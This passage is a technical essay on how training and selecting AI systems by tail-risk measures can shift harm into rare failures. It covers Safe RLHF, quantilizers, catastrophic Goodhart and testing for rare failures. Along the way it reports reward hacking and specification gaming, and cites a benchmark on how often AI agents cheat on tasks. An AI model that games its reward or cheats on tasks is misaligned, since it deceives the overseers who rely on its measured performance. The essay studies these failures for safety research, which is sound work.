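Suppose that p is 0.99 and a batch has 1,000 episodes, of which ten have losses above q. Nine of them exceed q by 1 and the tenth exceeds it by 100. The quantile gradient gives all ten the same weight, whereas the ES gradient gives the tenth 92% of the total. A policy change that left seven episodes exceeding q by 1 and two exceeding it by 100 would lower VaR, because only nine episodes would then exceed q, so training on VaR would favour it. Training on ES would oppose the change because the total excess would rise from 109 to 207.

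### Ten episodes in a thousand

In that batch, the other 990 episodes only help to locate q. At the 0.999 level, a single episode would determine the ES gradient.

Estimates of q are noisy too. Wang, Ng and Haskell (2019), in *A Multi-Level Simulation Optimization Approach for Quantile Functions*, give the approximate variance of a quantile estimated from n samples as

p(1 − p) / (n × f(q)²).

The density f(q) is small in the tail, so the variance of the quantile estimate is large there. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.03 for the median and 0.31 for the 0.99 quantile.

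Using moderately bad episodes to estimate the extreme ones can reduce the noise. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of tail shapes, to all losses above a threshold and compute ES from the fitted curve. With batches of 2,000 and p = 0.998, the plain estimate of ES relies on four episodes, while the fitted curve uses between 40 and 420, depending on the threshold. If no threshold gives a good fit, the algorithm uses the plain estimate.

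Extrapolation works if the extreme losses continue the pattern of the moderate ones, but it can't account for a separate kind of failure that is missing from the batch. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has a 1% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000, so in 99 updates out of 100 neither estimate of ES reflects it.

### How very safe cases pay for dangerous ones

A limit on average cost doesn't have this sampling problem, because every episode counts toward the average. But low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

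Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), a widely used method for language models, in 2023. It uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. A harm score of zero or less counts as safe. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero.

Suppose 95 of 100 prompts are harmless and five are dangerous. If the language model's responses to the harmless prompts each have a cost of −2, its responses to the dangerous ones can each have a cost of 38 while the average stays at zero. If the cost of each response to a harmless prompt falls to −3, the limit allows a cost of 57 on each dangerous prompt. Each one-unit reduction on the harmless prompts therefore allows 19 more units on each dangerous one. The seller in the earlier example moves losses into the tail at the same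 rate.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started from a language model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

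To fix this, they replace each cost C with (C)+, which is C if the response is unsafe and zero otherwise, so very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. The new penalty is the average excess over a fixed threshold, much like Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected losses. They tested the method on two open language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and used both the cost model and GPT-4 to judge the responses.

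| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on average cost | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, penalty on each unsafe response | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, limit on average cost | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
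| Llama3.2-3B, penalty on each unsafe response | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Alpaca results are more informative than the Llama results because the two trained Alpaca models have similar average costs, yet 9.4% of responses are unsafe with the average limit and 3.9% with the new penalty. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because other researchers had trained and released the model with the average limit. For Llama, the new penalty also greatly lowered the average cost, so some of the improvement may come from stronger general pressure towards safety. The table shows how often responses are unsafe, but not how harmful the remaining unsafe ones are.

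*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average harm, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. But a model that almost certainly meets this limit can still be dangerous on a few prompts.

Safe episodes can offset very unsafe ones even when costs are never negative. In common robot simulations, an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps, and a typical limit is an average of 25 per episode. A policy with no unsafe steps in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5% meets that limit exactly.

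### Experiments with simulated robots and hedging

Do losses beyond the trained level rise when a network learns from a quantile or ES objective? Few experiments have measured this.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to limit a high quantile of the cost. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to episodes with above-average costs, use it to estimate a quantile of the excess over the average, and require the average cost plus this excess to stay below 25. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as steering to a goal around hazards or running within a speed limit. Each method used six random seeds and ten million time steps, or about 10,000 full-length episodes.

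Their method generally kept the average cost below the limit, while a method with a plain average limit and one using ES under a normal approximation both exceeded it on some tasks. Their method also had the best ratio of reward to violation rate on seven of the eight tasks. But neither measure shows how severe the worst episodes were. The violation rate, for example, counts an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 900.

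The algorithm in this experiment also changes the confidence level during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. If the average stays below the limit for long enough, the extra term shrinks to zero and only the limit on the average cost remains. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a network trains against a fixed quantile.

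Davar and colleagues do fix the level, but their policies have a single parameter. In their first test, that parameter changes only the scale of the losses, so the same value minimises VaR and ES at every level, as with the elliptical portfolios. Risk shifting is therefore impossible in that test.

In the second test, a bank has sold a call option and chooses how much of its exposure to large price moves to cover with other options, which are expensive. In a simulation of a million price paths, covering about 60% gave the lowest ES at 0.999. Across 100 training runs, the extrapolated estimate of ES led to policies closer to this optimum than the plain estimate did, especially with only 1,000 paths per update. This is good evidence that extrapolation helps when tail data are scarce, but it doesn't show what happens to losses beyond the 0.999 level.

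In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extend the method to neural networks. Their network hedges a call option on a stock that occasionally jumps upwards. They trained one policy on the plain estimate of ES at 0.999 and another on the extrapolated estimate, with everything else the same. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of cases in which the option pays most. The table gives the hedging losses.

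| Measure | Plain ES | Extrapolated ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, 95% quantile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths, largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths, average loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95% quantile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On ordinary paths the two policies look almost identical, but on the extreme paths their average losses differ by more than 40%. The ordinary test may have missed the worst losses by chance, since even 100,000 paths can be too few to measure a tail this thin accurately. About 100 of its paths should have been extreme, and the first policy should have lost more than 49 on about five of those, yet its largest loss was 50.

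The extreme paths are as rare as the tail that both policies trained on, so the experiment mainly tests the trained level, not levels beyond it. Both policies also trained on ES, so without a third policy trained on the average loss or on VaR, the experiment can't show whether training on ES made the extreme losses better or worse.

### Experiments with language models

The only direct measurement beyond the trained level comes from language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the desired ES level as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. For comparison, they trained separate models at fixed levels, using a method from Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), and evaluated each at other levels.

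In one task, Pythia-70M, a very small language model, completes film reviews, and a classifier estimates the probability that each completed review is positive. The results below use 1 minus that probability as the loss.

| Level of ES in training | Average loss, worst 80% of responses | Average loss, worst 20% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
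| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Training at the 0.10 level, which is close to training on the plain average, reduced the loss over the worst 80% of responses by three quarters but raised the loss over the worst 20% by almost half. The models trained at 0.30 and 0.50 show a weaker version of the same pattern. Risk seems to have shifted within the tail, which ES permits.

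The evidence is weak, however. The standard deviation across the five random seeds was about 0.25, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.71 is only about two standard errors. The numbers in the last row also can't both be right. If the worst 20% of responses lose 0.71 on average and no loss is negative, the worst 80% must lose at least 0.18 on average, but the reported figure is 0.11. The row for 0.30 has the same problem.

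The pattern didn't appear in the other two tasks either. On prompts that invite toxic text, the average toxicity of the worst 20% of responses was 0.46 before fine-tuning, 0.29 after training at the 0.10 level and about 0.11 after training at the 0.90 level. On prompts that invite harmful advice, training at every level also made the worst 20% of responses much safer. In both tasks, training on nearly the whole distribution improved the tail, but less than training on the tail did.

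The strictest objective averages the worst 10% of responses, and the paper's comparison across levels stops at the worst 20%. The failures that matter most for safety are much rarer than either level.

A further limitation is that this work applies ES to the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always leads to a loss of 100 and the others never lead to any. ES at 0.99 over all responses is 100, but the average of the per-prompt ES values is 1, the same as the plain average loss. The objective therefore protects against unlucky responses to ordinary prompts but gives no extra weight to a rare kind of prompt on which the model always fails. Peng and colleagues' penalty handles this case better, because safe responses to other prompts can't offset the failure.

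Conformal risk control takes another approach and leaves the trained network alone. The developer tunes a setting, such as how confident a language model must be before it answers, on a set of labelled cases until the expected loss is provably below a target. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but that it holds at the scale of the labelled set. With 1,000 labelled cases and losses between 0 and 1, the lowest target that the standard method can guarantee is about 1 in 1,000. In its basic form it also limits an average, so it has the same blind spot for severity as other average limits. (Schwarzer and Niekum themselves train models to make their tails easier to forecast.)

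No study described here trains a network on a fixed quantile and then measures the average loss beyond it. This would be fairly easy to do in a simulator. One could train three identical networks, one on the average loss, one on VaR at 0.95 and one on ES at 0.95, then run each for a million episodes and compare the losses beyond 0.99 and 0.999. Until someone does this, the case that quantile training moves risk into the tail of a network's losses rests mostly on theory.

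### Do the conditions from finance hold for networks?

Basak and Shapiro's investor saves money by leaving the worst outcomes unprotected. In training, the corresponding gain is reward. A robot reaches its goal sooner by passing close to hazards, and a language model may earn a higher helpfulness score by answering a dangerous question. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, training with the average limit reduced the helpfulness score by 0.71 for Alpaca and 1.20 for Llama. If an objective leaves some cases out, the network can collect the reward in those cases without penalty.

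But a network's average loss isn't fixed in the way that the market fixes the average loss of someone who sells options. The new penalty made Alpaca safer and raised its helpfulness score by 1.01. A network that starts out performing badly can improve in ordinary and extreme cases together, which may be why the tail improved at every level in two of Liu and colleagues' tasks. Trade-offs between them should matter more once the easy improvements have run out.

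Both language-model methods also penalise divergence from the original model. This discourages large changes, but as the previous section showed, the usual divergence measure barely increases when a new failure occurs in 1% of cases.

A network can respond differently to every input it can distinguish, so in principle it could be careful with common prompts and careless with rare ones, much as an investor in a complete market chooses wealth separately for each outcome. In practice, the same parameters produce all the responses, so training on one prompt also changes the responses to similar ones. Caution or carelessness learned elsewhere can therefore carry over to rare cases that the objective ignores. How far a network can separate the cases depends on its size and on how distinctive the rare cases are, but none of these experiments varies either factor.

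In tasks with many steps, a policy can also reshape its losses by reacting to what has happened so far. Pérez Mendoza and Godin limit how much their hedging network can borrow, because otherwise it might learn to double its position after each loss to win the money back. This strategy nearly always ends in a small gain but occasionally in an enormous loss. Basak and Shapiro's investor gambles in a similar way near the deadline, and a cap on positions restrains both. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained their network on ES at 0.999 and still limited its borrowing, which suggests that they did not expect the objective to prevent such gambling by itself.

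Most of these methods fix the confidence level, but small batches make it imprecise in practice. Suppose a policy has a very large loss in exactly 1% of episodes, which VaR at 0.99 permits. About 42% of batches of 1,000 episodes will contain more than ten such losses, making the batch's VaR very large. If the share is 0.5%, only about 1% of batches will contain more than ten. Training on VaR should therefore keep the share below 1% by a safety margin, as minimising the worst VaR over similar models does, but it does not limit the size of the large losses.

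## Selecting a trained system by its measured failures

Developers often train several versions of a system, test them all and keep the ones that do best. This differs from training on a quantile because selection doesn't change any of the versions. Selection can still make the tail worse, because the versions they keep may have worse tails than the ones they discard.

### Mild failures that show and grave ones that don't

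Suppose that 90% of the candidates fail mildly and 10% fail gravely. Those that fail mildly do so in 1% of uses, and each failure does 1 unit of harm. Those that fail gravely do so in 0.01% of uses, and each failure does 10,000 units of harm. The developer runs each candidate through 300 independent tests and keeps only the candidates that pass all of them.

A candidate that fails with probability f passes with probability (1 − f)^300, which is 4.9% for the mild kind and 97% for the grave kind. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 44 of the 900 mild ones and 97 of the 100 grave ones pass. The table shows the loss from using a randomly chosen candidate once.

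| | All candidates | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Share that fail gravely | 10% | 69% |
| Average failure rate | 0.90% | 0.32% |
| Probability of a grave failure | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| Expected harm | 0.109 | 0.69 |
| VaR at 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| ES at 0.995 | 21 | 138 |

The failure rate falls to about a third, but expected harm rises about sixfold. VaR falls while a loss of 10,000 becomes seven times as likely. This is risk shifting, even though every candidate behaves as it did before the tests.

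More tests raise the expected harm. After 1,000 tests, almost every survivor is of the grave kind and expected harm is 1. Further tests reduce the number of survivors but don't make them safer, because all the grave candidates have the same failure rate. Longer testing helps only if the pool contains better candidates. If one candidate in 100 had a failure rate of zero, such candidates would make up two thirds of the survivors after 30,000 tests.

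Whether selection raises average harm depends on how harm varies with failure rate across candidates. Let w be a candidate's probability of passing and h its expected harm per use, which is its failure rate times the severity of a failure. The average harm among candidates that pass is E[wh] / E[w], where E is the average over all candidates. This is higher than the original average E[h] exactly when w and h are positively correlated. The average failure rate can't rise, because candidates that fail more often are less likely to pass. A developer who tracks only failure rates should therefore expect to see an improvement even if average harm rises.

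In the example, grave failures are 100 times rarer than mild ones but 10,000 times as severe, so a grave candidate does 100 times as much harm per use. If a grave failure caused a harm of 50 instead, a grave candidate would do half as much harm per use as a mild one. Selection would then lower expected harm by about 31%, although a loss of 50 would still become seven times as likely.

Selection reduces both the average failure rate and expected harm when the systems that fail gravely also fail often. Suppose the two kinds swap failure rates, so that the grave kind fails in 1% of uses and the mild kind in 0.01%. Selecting with the same 300 tests then cuts the average failure rate to a seventh and expected harm to an eighteenth.

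It isn't obvious which case is closer to real AI systems. A generally more competent system may have fewer failures of every kind, which favours the second case. But earlier testing will have removed the systems whose grave failures were common, so grave failures tend to be rare in the remaining systems.

Recording severity during the tests would help only partly. If a developer rejected candidates only for grave failures, expected harm would stay at about 0.106 instead of rising sixfold. But the developer would lose the reduction in failure rate, because every candidate with only mild failures would pass, and 97% of the candidates that can fail gravely would still pass too.

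### Choosing a classifier's threshold by VaR

In an experiment with real classifiers, selecting by a quantile made the tail look better. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) used trained networks that score each possible label and list every label whose score reaches a threshold. The candidates were 500 thresholds for the same network. The loss was the average of the share of true labels that the list left out and the share of wrong labels that it included.

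From 500 labelled examples, they computed an upper bound on every quantile of the loss at each candidate threshold. With 95% probability, the bounds hold for all quantiles and all thresholds at once. Averaging the bounds over the tail gives a bound on ES. They then chose the threshold that minimised the bound on the mean, on VaR or on ES. The table gives the bound on ES for each choice, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data.

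| Dataset | Chosen by mean | Chosen by VaR | Chosen by ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (objects in photographs) | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| CIFAR-100 (images of 100 classes) | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.627 |
| Go Emotions (emotions in online comments) | 0.700 | 0.627 | 0.570 |

On all three datasets, the bound on ES was lower when choosing by VaR than when choosing by the mean, but it was lowest when choosing by ES. On Go Emotions, choosing by VaR achieved a little over half of the possible reduction.

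The loss function suggests why. Each CIFAR-100 image has one true label, and the loss is at least 0.5 if the list omits it and at most 0.5 if the list includes it. The bound on VaR was 0.507 when the threshold was chosen by the mean, and 0.411 when it was chosen by VaR. A bound below 0.5 is possible only if the list includes the true label throughout the share of cases that VaR covers. This requires a lower threshold, which lists more labels for every image, including the difficult ones beyond the quantile.

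A single setting therefore controls ordinary cases and the tail together, much as the scale does for an elliptical portfolio. No loss can exceed 1, which also limits how bad the losses beyond the quantile can be. These thresholds therefore can't differ from one another in the ways that the two kinds of candidate in the earlier example do.

Choosing by VaR or ES improves the tail but raises the bound on the average loss. On CIFAR-100 that bound rose from 0.156 to 0.202 with VaR and to 0.353 with ES, because the lists include more wrong labels.

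The figures are guaranteed upper bounds, and actual losses can be much lower. For the MS-COCO threshold chosen by ES, the bound was 0.453, but the ES on separate test images was 0.208. The gap is partly because the method has to assume the largest possible loss for cases worse than any in the sample. That is tolerable when the largest loss is 1, but in the earlier example harm can reach 10,000. Since 300 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, the guaranteed limit on expected harm there would be about 100 for both kinds of candidate.

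If every failure counts the same, a more cautious measure can't improve the choice of system. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study classifiers whose answers are either right or wrong, and consider how high each one's error rate could be if the cases in deployment differed from the test cases by a limited amount. Earlier researchers had shown that this worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it, so a developer who picks the candidate with the fewest errors also picks the one with the lowest worst-case error rate.

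Allowing for a shift in the cases raises the number of tests needed. Suppose at least one candidate makes no errors, and the developer wants a worst-case error rate of at most ε. For one common measure of how far the cases may shift, the number of tests grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε when the cases don't shift.

Another approach is to give some candidates more tests than others. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025) compares alternatives by their tail indices, which describe how quickly the probability of extreme losses falls as losses grow. Its algorithm takes a few samples from each alternative, estimates the indices, and then allocates each new batch to reduce the chance of a wrong choice. This should use a testing budget better than giving every candidate 300 tests. But the index is estimated from observed losses, so it can't be estimated for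 a candidate that passes every test.

### How far selection can raise a probability

Selecting one of n candidates can multiply the probability of a bad event by at most n. Suppose each candidate has probability p of the event before selection. The event can happen to the chosen candidate only if it happens to at least one of the n, and the probability of that is at most n × p, whatever rule the developer uses to choose. For example, picking one of 20 candidates can raise a one-in-10,000 risk to at most one in 500.

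The same limit applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response. Let a be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the response in question, and b the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns this response with probability

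aⁿ − bⁿ ≤ n(a − b).

The inequality holds because a and b lie between 0 and 1, and a − b is the response's original probability. A rare response with the highest score becomes almost n times as likely.

If a developer keeps the top fraction q of candidates instead, the probability that a kept candidate is bad equals the probability that a candidate is both bad and kept, divided by q. This is at most p / q. In the example with mild and grave failures, 14.1% of candidates passed the tests, so no kind of candidate could become more than 7.1 times as common. The grave kind became 6.9 times as common because nearly all of them passed.

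Jessica Taylor built a proposal for safer AI agents on this bound. Her "quantilizer" ranks possible actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under some trusted source, such as human behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that picking from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of copying the source. It also mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply, so a plan that needs ten unusual actions in a row can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the source.

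*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guaranteed limit on harm also fails if the source's actions have unmeasured benefits as well as unmeasured harms. The two can offset each other on average in the source, but selection might drop the benefits and keep the harms.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks in which the measured reward differed from the real aim. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than reward-maximising agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on only one and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

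Developers more often use a softer restriction, a limit or penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. As before, this is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues explain, a limit ρ lets an event of probability p rise to the largest r that satisfies

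r log(r / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

For p = 1 in a million and ρ = 1 nat, the solution is r = 9.5%. The probability rises 95,000-fold, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and the formula multiplies that logarithm by the new probability, 0.095. The rarity of the event provides little protection, since even a probability of one in a billion could rise to 5.9%.

The table compares the restrictions at similar strength. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that many earlier papers had treated as exact. By that bound, choosing the best of six responses keeps the KL divergence within 1 nat. Sampling from the top 37% also keeps it within 1 nat. The chi-squared divergence is half the squared relative change in probability, averaged over the old distribution.

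| Restriction | Highest probability of an event that was one in a million |
|---|---|
| Sample from the top 37% | 2.7 in a million |
| Best of 6 | 6 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 1 | 1,400 in a million |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 95,000 in a million |

These are the largest increases that each restriction permits. Training pushes towards them only if the reward favours the event.

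### When errors in the reward have a heavy tail

A reward model sometimes gives a high score to a bad response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty limits the effect of such errors. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of a response and X is the error. Training maximises the average of U, minus β times the KL divergence from the original model.

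The answer depends on whether U has a heavy tail under the original model, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If it does, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the probability of all other rewards. The average reward rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the old probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

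For example, suppose the reward exceeds x with probability x^−3 for x > 1, so its average is 1.5, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Old probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.5 |

If rewards were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

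If V has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average of V from rising above its original level. The measured reward can then grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the theorem doesn't show that the model becomes worse. But by the same construction, if the original model's harm has a heavy tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence can have arbitrarily large expected harm, so a small divergence is no evidence of safety.

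This part of the argument assumes that the reward has no upper limit, but not that errors are independent of usefulness. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that what training finds depends on its dynamics. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case usefulness could grow too.

The paper also considers plain selection, where a developer keeps only outputs whose score U is above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. Here it does assume that the error X and the usefulness V are independent. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average usefulness of the kept outputs returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If X has a tail lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, average usefulness grows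 without bound.

Independence between error and usefulness is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues show that without it, light-tailed, unbiased errors don't ensure that selecting for high scores selects useful outputs. In their example, usefulness V is standard normal, and the score is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. High scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and as the threshold rises, the average usefulness of the outputs that pass goes to zero, the same as with no selection. Dependence of this kind may explain why usefulness has fallen under strong optimisation in experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

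The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for unusually high-scoring inputs. A policy that chose the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The gains in the table above need much less divergence, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs and both models are now old.

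A different divergence can remove the problem in theory. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probabilities, with the average again taken under the new distribution. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and averaging the ratio itself penalises large increases more heavily. In the last row of the table, the KL divergence is 0.0024 but the Rényi divergence is 16.

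They prove that a Rényi limit caps the average reward if the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. Under the same condition, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Many heavy tails meet this condition, but the power law in the example does not. For that power law, a Rényi limit of order 2 still caps the average reward because the variance is finite, and a limit of 1 lets the average rise by at most 1.14. In experiments where they deliberately made the reward's tail heavy, Rényi limits of higher order kept the measured reward closer to a separate reward that stood in for the true aim. However, capping the measured reward doesn't ensure that usefulness improves.

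Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they call for a limit on optimisation itself.

A simpler remedy is to put upper and lower limits on the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can cause a different failure when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent trading shares has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both earn the minimum reward.

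## How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

In the example of selection by clean tests, a system that failed gravely once in 10,000 uses passed 300 tests 97% of the time. A short calculation shows how many tests would probably have exposed the failure. But it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for tests of AI systems, so the low failure rates that developers publish can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

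### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a system fails in a share r of cases, and a developer tests it on n cases drawn independently from the same population. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − r, so all n do with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n.

For small r this is close to 1 − e^(−nr), so the result depends almost entirely on nr, the average number of failures in n tests.

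| Number of tests | Failure once in 1,000 cases | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases will appear once on average in 10,000 tests, but a developer who runs that many has a 37% chance of missing it. For a failure that occurs at rate r, a developer needs about 3/r tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4.6/r tests for a 99% chance.

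When a system has many rare failure modes, testing can find some of them and still miss most. If 100 different faults each cause a failure once in 10,000 cases, the system fails in 1% of cases, and 1,000 tests turn up about ten failures. Fixing the nine or ten faults behind those failures leaves about 90 others, so the failure rate falls only from 1% to about 0.9%.

The same formula applies to deployment, where n is much larger. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Gray Swan points out that agents have many chances to cheat each day. At that rate, an agent with 50 chances a day would cheat at least once on a third of days.

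### What a clean record supports

A developer who has seen no failures can turn the formula around and ask which failure rates would make such a record surprising. Setting the probability of a clean record to 5% gives

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, 300 clean tests support a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000. If the tests produce one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

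The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a system would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. The difference matters when a developer picks among several systems. Suppose 20 candidates each have a 1% failure rate. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Applying the rule of three to that candidate would give an upper limit just under 1%, which is below its true failure rate. The developer can avoid this error by testing the chosen candidate on 300 fresh cases.

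### More inputs, more tries or more test dates

A developer can run more tests by adding inputs, trying each input several times, or rerunning the whole test later. Which of these helps depends on what causes the failures.

The table gives the chance of seeing a failure in 30,000 tests of a system that fails once in 10,000 cases overall. It covers three causes of failure and three ways of allocating the tests.

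| Cause of the failures | 30,000 inputs, once each | 3,000 inputs, 10 times each | 300 inputs, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails once in 10,000 tries | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% of inputs fail once in 100 tries | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| 0.01% of inputs fail every time | 95% | 26% | 3% |

When inputs are drawn at random, spreading a fixed number of tries over more inputs never lowers the chance of seeing a failure. An input that has produced no failure in ten tries is probably safe, so an eleventh try is less likely to reveal one than a first try on a new input. If the system is deterministic, a second try on the same input adds nothing. Language model outputs are usually partly random, so repeating a prompt can help, but only to find failures that occur on some tries and not others.

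Repeated tries are still useful for measuring how reliably an input causes a failure, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. Rerunning an old test case can also be much quicker than writing a realistic new one.

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 fresh cases every week. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 9.5% chance of appearing in any one week. Over a year, the developer runs 52,000 cases and has a 99.4% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the developer instead reruns the same 1,000 cases on an unchanged, deterministic system, the chance stays at 9.5% for the whole year.

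The timing of the tests affects how much harm occurs before anyone notices the failure. With weekly runs, the chance of having seen it reaches 50% after about seven weeks. If people use the system 100,000 times a week, it will have failed about 70 times by then. Running all 52,000 cases before release gives the same 99.4% chance without exposing users, but it can't detect a fault introduced by a later update. If an update causes the failure halfway through the year, the remaining weekly runs still have a 93% chance of catching it.

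Fixed cases become useful again after an update, because a case that used to pass may now fail. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company describes tracking fixed sets of cases across model generations for this purpose. (Recalculating a bank's VaR limit more often, by contrast, restrains the trader without producing any new observations of rare losses.)

### Why severity is harder to estimate

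Every test improves the estimate of how often a system fails, but only the failures provide information about how bad a failure is. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer who runs 30,000 tests can expect three failures from which to estimate severity.

Suppose 99% of failures do 1 unit of harm and the other 1%, the grave failures, do 10,000 units, so the average harm per failure is about 101 units. There is a 97% chance that the 30,000 tests contain no grave failure. In that case, the developer would estimate the average at 1 unit and understate expected harm about a hundredfold, even with a good estimate of the failure rate. The developer would need three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one grave failure.

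More generally, let S be the severity of a failure. Estimating expected harm to the same relative accuracy as the failure rate takes about

E[S²] / E[S]²

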